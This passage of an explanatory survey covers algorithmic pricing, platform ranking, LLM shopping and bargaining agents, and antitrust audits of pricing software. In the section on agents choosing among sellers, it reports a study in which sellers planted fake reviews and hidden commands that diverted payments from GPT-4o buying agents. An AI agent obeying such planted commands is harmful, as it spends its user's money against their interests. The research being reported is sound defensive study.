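| Both sellers, competing | 1.473 | 0.715 | 0.223 each |
| Both sellers, at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 0.327 | 0.338 each |
| Cheaper seller only, sellers undercut | 1.00 | 1.005 | 0 each |
| Cheaper seller only, sellers take turns | 1.80 | 0.291 | 0.276 each |
| Seller on show has an advantage of 0.27 | 1.27 | 0.743 | 0.256 and 0 |

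This example is simpler than the rules Johnson and colleagues tested, but their results follow the same logic. In theory, even the simple rule can greatly help buyers when sellers are patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learning sellers, low prices could require a rule that uses past behaviour and treats sellers unequally. Such rules stopped these sellers from passing demand back and forth and sharing the profit.

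When a platform treats sellers unequally, one of two equally good sellers can earn nothing, as in the last row of the table. A small seller that loses its place may not survive long enough to win it back, and if it leaves, the platform can no longer use competition to discipline the remaining seller. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the platform was favouring a seller because of the rule or out of self-interest.

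### How the platform's fee changes its aims

A platform will use its ranking to lower prices only if it benefits from lower prices, which depends on the kind of fee it charges. The table shows what a platform would earn in the same market under three kinds of fee, ignoring any effect of the fee on sellers' prices.

| Both sellers charge | 0.20 per sale | 15% of revenue | 15% of sellers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
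| 1.30 | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.044 |
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.189 | 0.208 | 0.067 |
| 1.73 | 0.171 | 0.222 | 0.094 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.101 |

If the platform charges a fixed fee per sale, it wants as many sales as possible and therefore prefers low prices. If it takes a share of revenue, it prefers a price of 1.73, which is more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If it takes a share of profit, it prefers the monopoly price, as a cartel would.

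Johnson and colleagues' main analysis uses a fee per sale, which aligns the platform's interests with buyers'. Their *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) extends the analysis to platforms that take a share of revenue instead, as some real ones do. Amazon's commission, for example, averages about 15 percent of the price. A platform still trying to attract buyers may want lower prices than its commission alone would suggest, as Uber apparently did in Houston.

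The platform can also take back what buyers gain from steering. If it shows only the cheaper seller, the sellers stop colluding and undercut each other until the price equals their unit cost plus the platform's fee. The most profitable fee is then 0.80, which brings the price to 1.80. The platform collects the monopoly profit of 0.552, the sellers earn nothing, and buyers keep 0.291.

Sellers might avoid such fees by charging less on their own websites. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) shows that the ranking can discourage this too. If the platform ranks sellers by their past sales on it, a seller that draws customers away with a lower price elsewhere will fall in the ranking. This can have the same effect as a contract forbidding lower prices elsewhere.

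### Selling access to buyers

Many platforms earn money from advertising instead of or as well as commissions. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) models a monopoly platform that knows how much each buyer would value each seller's products, while buyers have only a rough idea. Each seller pays a lump sum for a "managed campaign", in which the platform decides which buyers see the seller's products. The platform shows each buyer the best match.

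The platform matches buyers with sellers efficiently. But buyers know that the recommended seller is usually their best match, and looking further takes effort, so they consider no one else. The platform can therefore steer all its buyers away from a seller that refuses to pay.

A platform can gain bargaining power over sellers by knowing better than buyers which seller suits them. Suppose a seller is the best match for 50 of the platform's buyers and would earn $10 from each. If those buyers already knew this, the seller could refuse to advertise and still make most of the sales, so it would pay the platform little. If they rely on the platform's recommendation, the seller would lose all 50 sales by refusing, so it would pay almost $500.

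Buyers in this model can still go to the recommended seller's own website, which limits the platform's power over them. If the seller charges too much on the platform, they will buy from its website instead. The seller responds partly by making the offer on its website less attractive, so that fewer buyers switch. People who never use the platform then get worse products than they otherwise would.

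The platform keeps most of the surplus it creates. It has to compensate sellers only for what they lose by lowering their prices on the platform and making their other offers worse. Bergemann and Bonatti also prove that the platform earns more from lump sums than from commissions. Because these payments come out of sellers' profits, the platform has little reason to make sellers compete.

In the model, if buyers on the platform already knew what each seller's products were worth to them, the platform's fees would fall but prices would stay the same, so only sellers would gain. If the platform also had to show every seller's outside offers, sellers would have to compete, and prices would fall both on and off the platform. Buyers would also gain if the platform could use only their ranking of the sellers, not how much they would pay.

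Bergemann and Bonatti derive these results from a model of a single platform without rivals and do not test them on data. They cite estimates suggesting that managed campaigns, the selling method in the model, generate over 80 percent of digital advertising.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

Amazon is both a platform and a large retailer. Shepardson reports for Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses it of raising prices beyond its own site with a secret algorithm called Project Nessie, which allegedly identified products for which other online shops would follow an Amazon price increase. The FTC says this cost American households more than $1 billion.

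The alleged method is a form of price leadership, and it would work best against shops that automatically match Amazon's prices. Suppose Amazon sells 1,000 units of a product a day at $20 each, at a cost of $15 each, and so earns $5,000. If it raises the price to $22 and nobody follows, it might lose half of its sales and earn $3,500. If the other shops follow, it might lose only 5 percent of its sales and earn $6,650. With a program that predicts who will follow, Amazon can identify where an increase is safe. The other shops don't have to agree to anything or even know that the program exists.

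Amazon says that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, which it says was meant to stop its price matching from producing unusual outcomes and was abandoned several years ago. The FTC's and Amazon's descriptions could both fit software that decides when to stop following a rival's price. Deciding between them would require evidence of whether the software chose products whose prices had fallen unusually low or products on which rivals would follow an increase from a normal level.

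No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true. Law360 reports that New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over the project in March 2025, and that in April the court confirmed the FTC's authority to bring its own case. The trial is set for 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

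## Markets where buyers also use learning agents

Advertisers can use automated programs to bid for clicks, and shoppers can use assistants built on language models to search, bargain and pay. An agent can compare more offers than a person would, which should help buyers. But a seller that understands how the agent learns or chooses may be able to exploit it.

### Free at first, expensive later

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller whose buyer uses a mean-based no-regret learner, which nearly always picks the option with the best average payoff so far.

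In a scaled-up version of their example, a seller with no costs serves four buyers for 1,200 rounds. Each buyer wants one unit per round. Two of them value a unit at $1, one at $2 and one at $4, and the seller can't tell them apart. A fixed price of $1, $2 or $4 brings in $4 a round, or $4,800 in total. The units are worth $9,600 to the buyers.

Suppose the seller accepts only two bids, $0 and $4. A bid of $0 gets nothing. A bid of $4 gets the unit, which is free in the first 600 rounds and costs $4 after that. Each program keeps bidding $4 as long as its total surplus from doing so is above zero.

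| Buyer's value per unit | Total surplus after round 600 | After round 800 | After round 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $600 | $0, so it stops bidding | $0 |
| $2 | $1,200 | $800 | $0 |
| $4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |

The programs learn to bid high during the free rounds, and later losses take a long time to outweigh that record. The $1 buyers pay $4 a unit for 200 rounds, and the $2 buyer pays it for 600. The seller collects $6,400, a third more than any fixed price would bring.

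With more options, the seller can take nearly the full $9,600. Each option gives nothing at first, then is free for a while, then costs the maximum price. The seller staggers these periods so that every buyer purchases in every round and ends up with almost no surplus. The same schedule works whatever the buyers' values are, so the seller only needs to know what kind of program they use. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) presents an auction in which the seller also takes nearly the full value when several mean-based buyers compete for one item.

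A buyer can limit the damage by never bidding more than a unit is worth to it, but the seller can still gain by starting with a high price and cutting it later. Suppose only bids of $2 win in the first 400 rounds, and bids of $1 also win after that. The $4 buyer keeps paying $2 to the end, because the total surplus from bidding $1 takes all 800 remaining rounds to catch up with the total from bidding $2. The seller collects $5,600.

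These schemes are most relevant to buyers who purchase the same thing thousands of times, because sellers have no such history for a household that buys a washing machine once a decade. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers on the search engine Bing behave much like no-regret learners. They also point out that a start-up bidding on its own name may be the only bidder, and that the search engine can change the minimum price.

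### Learning algorithms that protect the buyer

In the example, the $2 buyer would have kept $800 if it had stopped bidding when the $1 buyers did. Braverman and colleagues use this observation to design an algorithm that runs a separate learner for each value the buyer might have. Besides placing ordinary bids, each learner can copy what the learner for a lower value would do.

A buyer using this algorithm would not have done noticeably better by acting as if its value were lower. Likewise, no bidder in a truthful auction gains by pretending to value the item less. The economist Roger Myerson showed that such an auction cannot earn more from a single buyer than the best fixed price does. So over a long enough period, the seller in the example cannot earn noticeably more than $4 a round, whatever it tries.

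*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis to two-player games in general. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player choose the best response. Against any no-regret learner, a player can earn at least about this much. If the learner has no swap regret, the player cannot earn more. But in some games where the learner has three or more choices, a player can earn more if the learner is mean-based.

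According to Hartline, low swap regret helps because a program that has it keeps separate records for the rounds in which it chose each option, so it starts collecting fresh data as soon as it switches options. A mean-based program instead evaluates each option on all past rounds, including those before its opponent changed tactics.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary, since any learner without it can lose out in some game. Low swap regret is not always sufficient when a player has private information, such as a buyer whose value changes from round to round. For such cases, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, define a stronger condition, low profile swap regret, which is both necessary and sufficient.

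Even the best of these buyer algorithms only stops a seller from earning more than it could by announcing its strategy in advance. A seller without rivals can still charge the monopoly price.

### Bargaining with a weaker model

Language models can bargain in ordinary words, so the quality of a buyer's model may matter as much as its learning rule. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and real estate. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received the budget.

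OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. Changing the seller's model affected the average discount far more than changing the buyer's. The discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across seller models when the buyer was GPT-3.5, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when the seller was GPT-3.5.

Buyers' agents with larger budgets also settled more readily and won smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. Some paid more than the retail price or exceeded their budget. This behaviour produces something close to personalised pricing, even if the seller knows nothing about the customer.

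Other tests suggest that sellers have the advantage. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models scored higher as sellers than as buyers on two measures of bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some buyers good alternatives and little time pressure, and found that models responded inconsistently to this stronger position.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got better deals in both roles. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a similar trend among Google's Gemini models but not across all the models it tested.

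Both sides can lose from slow bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that when the seller made the first offer in supply-chain negotiations, agents reached a deal 99 percent of the time but took about three rounds, twice as many as ideally rational bargainers. After the cost of delay, the agents achieved 66 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 93 percent for the rational bargainers.

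### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining by AI agents on behalf of real people, with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded on Slack without consulting them.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees then exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

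In the mixed runs, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same items, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of 12 to 13 percent of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The buyer's model mattered about as much as the seller's, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

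The employees barely noticed the difference in results. They rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both parties. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. The sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. But if the difference is this unclear side by side, a shopper who sees only one result has little chance of detecting it.

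### Agents choosing among many sellers

Most shopping involves choosing between sellers more than haggling with one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this. One set of agents represents customers, and another represents restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays.

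A suitable order is worth twice its average price to the customer, so at that price the customer's surplus equals the business's revenue. An unsuitable order is worth nothing. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer surplus. Agents using the open model Qwen3-14B did badly, sometimes stopping before paying or buying far too much. The customers were simulated, so the experiment could not test whether people would notice a poor agent.

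Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced consumer surplus by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the listed businesses.

The buyers' agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and market. The tendency was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer when the offers are equally good, but if agents don't wait for better ones, a business gains more from replying quickly than from cutting its price.

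The order of search results had little effect on the stronger models in this market. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a clearer position bias. Agents chose the first option in 56 percent of 14,976 trials, and almost always did so when prices were equal. The study also measured how large a price increase each seller cue could offset. For GPT-4o choosing headphones, some cues offset an increase of less than 1 percent and others more than 20 percent.

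Dishonest sellers can go further by manipulating buyers' agents. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but hidden commands often diverted every payment from agents using GPT-4o. Agents built on newer models may resist better, but sellers will have more reason to look for weaknesses as more people use agents.

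### Sponsored products and platform badges

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), agents built on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight products, and the products' positions on the page varied between trials. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that agents in this research responded differently to "sponsored" labels and to a platform's own endorsements.

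*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which a badge such as "Top Pick" multiplies a product's odds of selection by 3.3, while a "Sponsored" label cuts them by 30 percent. These figures are assumptions based on earlier studies, but if they are roughly right, a platform could earn more by selling endorsements that agents trust than by selling labelled advertisements.

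A platform's own assistant could also steer shoppers by talking to them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. An AI that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored e-books persuaded far more people to select them than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could swap their book for $1, those the AI had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep the book.

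### Whether prices fall

Despite these biases, shopping agents could lower prices for everyone by making comparison easier. If more buyers notice a small price cut, sellers have more reason to make one. In the two-seller market from the first section, the spread of buyers' tastes was 0.25. Suppose part of that spread came from careless comparison, and shopping agents reduce the total spread to 0.10. The competitive price then falls from 1.473 to 1.20.

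The monopoly price falls much less, from 1.925 to 1.87. Sellers therefore gain more from avoiding competition than before, 0.283 each per round instead of 0.115. Undercutting also becomes more profitable, and the two changes nearly cancel out. With permanent punishment, the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price is about 0.40, compared with 0.39 before. More careful buyers benefit more from competition between sellers, but in this market they make tacit collusion barely harder.

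*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) likewise suggests that agents' lower search costs and better information can intensify competition. In one case that *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses, a firm's price and profit are both lower when an AI agent does the shopping. But *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a model by Lucier and colleagues in which lower search costs can help buyers even after sellers respond, while better-informed search can soften competition, possibly because an agent that knows exactly which product suits its owner has less reason to switch for a small discount.

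Field evidence is still limited. Huang and Xiao cite a 2025 experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a shopping tool showed people the full price, including fees that sellers usually reveal late in a purchase. The tool eliminated most of the overcharge that late disclosure caused its users. It is harder to determine how sellers respond once many customers have such tools.

Huang and Xiao simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each rental had a daily rate of about $70, a refuelling charge and an optional extra that the renter had to cancel to avoid paying for. Half the renters received an assistant. Assistants that could cancel the extra themselves raised the share of timely cancellations from 36 to 97 percent, and assistants that could only give advice raised it to 93 percent.

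Renters with these assistants saved $13.70 a day when sellers could not change their terms. When sellers could respond, they cut their fees but raised the daily rate by $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70. Lower bills accounted for $5.00 of that, and the other $3.70 came from avoided taxi fares for renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car.

Renters without an assistant also pay the higher daily rate, so they could be covering part of what renters with assistants save. In the main simulation, their spending rose by only $0.40 a day, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the simulated renters read the terms on 83 percent of days, whereas the rate for real shoppers in field studies is 1 percent or less. In a variant with simpler renters who did not read the terms, people without assistants paid $5.60 more, although the margin of error included zero.

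Sellers can also block the assistants. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with an assistant cancelled at most 13 percent of rentals in time.

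## Detecting and restraining harmful pricing algorithms

### Why high prices are usually lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A seller that keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to do the same has not agreed to anything. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) traces how US courts reached this position. In 1939 and 1946 the Supreme Court found conspiracies without any explicit agreement, but in 1993 it described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

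Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, gives two reasons why the law tolerates tacit collusion. Parallel prices are weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers also raise prices together when costs or demand rise. Courts also lack a good remedy, since they would have to set prices or restrict the publication of prices. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how a court could tell a firm to ignore how its competitors would probably respond to its prices. Sethi argues that pricing algorithms help courts overcome both problems.

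Plaintiffs with no direct evidence of an agreement need "plus factors", which are circumstantial evidence that the sellers did not act independently. A typical example is a price increase that would have lost a firm money if its rivals had not joined in.

EU and UK law also cover "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. In the *Eturas* case, a travel-booking website told the agencies using it that it had capped their discounts. The European Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they publicly distanced themselves from the cap, reported it or offered other evidence, such as regularly giving bigger discounts. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, thinks this reasoning applies even more strongly to firms that pay for software knowing that it reduces competition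 and that it is available to their rivals. But when two programs learn separately to keep prices high, no one sends or receives such a message. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, sees this as a gap in EU competition law.

### Auditing a seller's own records

Hartline and colleagues propose a test that needs no evidence of an agreement. Every seller using a pricing algorithm would have to show low swap regret, meaning that it could not have earned much more by consistently replacing each price it charged with some other price. Any seller can meet this standard, whatever its rivals do.

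Their example market shows how private information can help a seller pass a weaker test based on external regret. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose seller 2 charges 0.66, and seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, earning 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so seller 1 has no external regret even though it matches its rival's high price for most buyers. It does have swap regret, because replacing only the 0.66 with 0.52 would have earned 0.197.

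For each round, the auditor needs the price charged, the quantity sold and the probability with which the program chose each price. Rivals' prices and the program's code are unnecessary. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate what each price would have sold, by dividing actual sales by the probability of the price charged and entering zero for the other prices. If a price with a 20 percent chance sells one unit, the auditor records five units for it. These estimates are far off in any single round but correct on average.
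2. For each price charged, find the replacement that would have raised estimated profit the most, and add up the gains.
3. Repeat this for every unit cost the seller might plausibly have, and keep the lowest total.
4. Add a margin of error. The seller passes if the result is at most twice the target regret.

The original audit works only if the seller tries each price on its list at least occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* removes this condition by assuming that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it did try, so missing data counts against the seller. A language model that has settled on one price would fail the audit even if it were competing, unless its owner added random price tests. The cheaper design that Bichler and colleagues studied, in which the model assigns probabilities to a list of prices, would be easier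 to audit.

The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k·p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price, r the target regret, α the accepted chance of error and π the lowest probability the program gives to any price it uses. With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.01, a 5 percent chance of error and a lowest probability of 1 percent, this comes to 169 billion rounds. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero could not pass before about 42 billion rounds, because the margin of error alone would be too large. At one price a second, that takes over 1,300 years.

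More experiments would shorten the wait, but they also add regret. Choosing a price at random 10 percent of the time, which gives each of the ten prices at least a 1 percent chance, can increase regret by as much as 0.10, ten times the target. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the audit suits only online markets with very frequent sales. The definition is useful now, but the test must become far more statistically efficient before an authority could apply it to a landlord or a petrol station.

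### Who would pass or fail wrongly

Because the auditor doesn't know a seller's costs, a high price can look like the competitive price of a high-cost seller. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* simulated two Q-learners without memory in the market above. Most runs ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, seller 1 would pass the audit if the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible. This is because a competing seller with a cost of 0.26 would also charge 0.60 against a rival charging 0.65.

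This comparison leaves out the margin of error. If it were included, every seller would have failed after only a million rounds. More data would solve that problem but would not clear up the confusion about costs. An authority could investigate which costs are reasonable in the market, or require software vendors to record the costs their clients enter.

The audit would also fail some sellers that are doing the best they can. In the example based on Brown and MacKay's theory, the slow seller charges 1.50 because its faster rival will partly match any price cut. If the rival kept its price at 1.25, the slow seller would earn 0.14 more a week by charging 1.125, so it has high regret. But once the rival responded, the cut would leave the slow seller worse off. To pass the audit, it would have to ignore its rival's reactions, and Breyer thought a court could not sensibly give an order of that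 kind. Hartline accepts that people may disagree about whether such a seller is colluding, but argues that it is clearly not competing.

A definition based on regret therefore covers much more than Harrington's, which requires a reward-punishment scheme. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) build a model that rules out every channel for explicit or tacit collusion. Prices in the model still repeatedly reach collusive levels, but Harrington's definition does not count this as collusion.

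*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) requires, at a minimum, that any definition of collusion leave each seller some reasonable way to price that does not count as collusion. A good pricing program has to learn the best response to demand that stays the same from round to round. A program that settles at a high price because its rival chooses between prices of 5 and 10 by coin toss is therefore not colluding, and any blame belongs to the rival.

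### Inspecting and certifying programs

An authority could examine a firm's pricing program instead of its sales records. Hartline and colleagues object that code reviews are expensive and can expose trade secrets, and that it is hard to predict a neural network's prices from its code. Tests with simulated market data can cover only a tiny share of the situations a program might face. A firm could also build software that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

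A simpler check is whether a program uses its rivals' past prices, which would let it punish their price cuts. This check can miss collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can also learn to punish their own price cuts by following them with a spell of low prices. This can make a cut unprofitable even if the rival never reacts, and banning rivals' prices as an input would not prevent it.

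These weaknesses also limit what a certificate can guarantee. One proposal in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* would require sellers to prove mathematically that their programs meet a formal specification, and another would require every program to pass a standard set of tests. Certification is attractive because sellers often cannot tell what their software has learned, and platforms such as Airbnb and eBay need to know which pricing tools they can safely recommend.

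A pricing program's behaviour depends on the rivals it faces and the instructions it is given. Calvano and colleagues' trained Q-learners lost most of their profit gain when they faced new rivals, and a few words in a prompt can substantially change the prices a language model sets. A certificate for an AI agent would therefore have to cover its prompt and settings as well as the model, and the agent would need regular checks once in use.

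The audit of sales records avoids this problem because it is based on what happened rather than what the program might do. Suppose a seller tosses a coin to decide whether to run a colluding program or a competing one. If the coin selects the competing program, the seller passes, as it should under this approach, but the result doesn't show which program the next toss will select. Chassang and Ortner have suggested going further by requiring sellers to attach a second program that keeps the regret of the first one low. This would constrain prices directly, but it would also catch the slow seller in Brown and MacKay's theory.

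### Testing for an agreement with a vendor

Investigators can more easily measure how prices change as more competitors adopt the same software. Harrington uses these price changes to test whether the software's users have an agreement with the vendor. The test, published in final form in 2025, extends the earlier theory from a vendor and two sellers to many sellers.

Each seller faces the demand

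a − b · (own price) + d · (rivals' average price),

where a varies and has an average of μ. If firms adopt the software independently, the vendor's best design again keeps the average price at the competitive level,

(μ + b·c) / (2b − d),

where c is the unit cost. The share of sellers using the software does not appear in this formula.

If the users have an agreement, the vendor instead maximises their joint profit, as a cartel manager would. The more sellers join, the fewer outsiders remain to undercut them, and the higher the best price becomes. With the numbers from the earlier example (b = 1, d = 0.6, c = 10 and μ = 100), Harrington's formulas give these average prices:

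| Share of sellers using the software | Everyone, if there is no agreement | Users, if they have an agreement | Non-users, if the users have an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78.6 | 84.8 | 79.2 |
| 50% | 78.6 | 93.8 | 81.3 |
| 75% | 78.6 | 107.6 | 85.6 |
| 100% | 78.6 | 130.0 | |

An investigator using this test needs to know which firms adopted the software, what they charged and what else could have affected their prices. Adoption must vary over time or between places. Harrington prefers this test to simply comparing users with non-users, because low-cost firms may be more likely to adopt and would then charge less even as members of a cartel. The test fails if every firm belongs to the cartel whether or not it uses the software, since the price would then be at the monopoly level throughout.

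Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods comes close to this test. Rents in YieldStar buildings rose with the program's local share, although rising costs or errors in estimating demand could also explain the increase.

Harrington's own paper, *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, suggests another explanation, which is that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' support or even knowledge. Prices might then rise with adoption even though no client had agreed to anything. The test is therefore better evidence that the software reduces competition than that its users conspired.

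Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, adds a second test for investigators who have obtained the software in court proceedings. They would change the adoption rate in the program and see how its recommended prices respond at each level of demand. In the paper's example, adoption rises from half of the sellers to all of them. Software designed without an agreement then lowers its recommended price from 64 to 54 when demand is weak and raises it from 93 to 104 when demand is strong. Software designed for a cartel raises the weak-demand price from 80 to 105 and the strong-demand price from 108 to 155.

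### Whether to limit data or what the software maximises

The RealPage settlement mainly restricts the data the software may use. In a 2026 article, Harrington argues that restrictions on data sharing are the wrong solution, partly because data sharing is weak evidence of an agreement. Courts in the housing cases accepted that landlords acted against their own interests by giving confidential data to a vendor that also served their rivals. Harrington replies that a firm can benefit from better pricing whether or not its rivals sign up. A client that receives only a recommended price also learns almost nothing about its rivals' data.

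Data limits also don't change the vendor's aim. In the example above, the vendor only needs to know how strong demand is, and it may be able to learn that from public information.

However, Harrington also finds that a vendor can sustain a higher markup when its software is more useful, because a client that leaves to undercut the others gives up a better service. Data limits that make the software less useful should therefore also make clients more willing to leave. In Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal's (2026) model, sharing information lowers total welfare when one vendor designs every seller's algorithm but raises it when sellers design their own. Sharing also harms buyers more under a common vendor. These results support limits on the data a shared vendor may pool, but not a general rule against using competitors' data.

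### What recent laws forbid

State law has changed faster than federal law. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any pricing method, in any industry, that two or more firms use and that relies on competitors' data. Firms may not use such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, nor may they coerce others into adopting its recommended prices. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

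Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes two narrower laws on rents. Since 15 December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents or lease terms with algorithms that analyse information from several landlords, even if that information is public. RealPage challenged the law in November 2025, arguing that it violated free speech and due process. Connecticut's ban on rent-setting software, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anonymised data from third parties but exempts public data about competitors. It therefore does not cover software that uses public data on rents to maximise landlords' joint profit. New York's ban does, but it also covers software that uses rivals' rents only to estimate demand correctly.

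New York also has a disclosure law for personalised prices, which took effect in November 2025. Sellers that use a customer's personal data to set a price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A shopper who sees this notice still doesn't know whether the price is higher or lower than other people's. Random price tests like Instacart's probably wouldn't require the notice.

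US Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in February 2024. US agencies used to have a "safe harbour" for exchanges of information between competitors. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that wants the safe harbour restored, lists the conditions that applied. A third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be over three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five firms, none with a weight above 25 percent. These conditions make it harder to identify one firm's prices, but a vendor could meet all of them and still recommend cartel prices.

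In the EU and the UK, authorities rely on the general rules against anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2018 that widespread use of a single algorithm could raise prices.

### How far authorities should go

In *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Gardner and Londoño (2026) argue that existing law is enough. They point out that the Las Vegas hotel case failed while the RealPage case produced a settlement. An appeals court has since revived a similar suit over Atlantic City hotels, in which the use of non-public data was an issue. Gardner and Londoño would rather make it easier for competitors to enter, for instance by relaxing zoning laws that restrict new housing. In *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements*, Abbott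 (2025) warns that lawsuits may discourage firms from using efficient software.

Gardner and Londoño's case is strongest for programs that learn on their own. Den Boer and colleagues see little reason yet for agencies to suspect autonomous collusion, and Harrington noted in 2024 that nobody had documented it in a real market. Work on language models has since weakened the argument that learning takes too long, but it has not produced evidence from real markets. Random entry did disrupt collusion in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, as Gardner and Londoño also stress, but the sellers still earned far more than competitive profits.

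Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, proposes assessing pricing systems by traits such as strategic commitment instead of applying a theory of collusion built around human behaviour. Authorities could then consider unequal repricing speeds, which can raise prices without any agreement or punishment. But this approach would also mean regulating ordinary commercial choices, such as how often a shop changes its prices.

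Whether a ban would help or hurt buyers depends on the market. In Harrington's two-seller example, buyers lose when each seller gets its own software to track demand, so they would gain from a ban. But riders gain from Uber's surge pricing. The sellers in Harrington's example can always supply more at the same cost, whereas drivers are scarce at busy times. Hotel rooms and apartments are also scarce at times, so a complete ban could hurt buyers there. A rule that each client's price must maximise only that client's profit would preserve more of the benefit, but an authority would need access to the vendor's software to enforce it.
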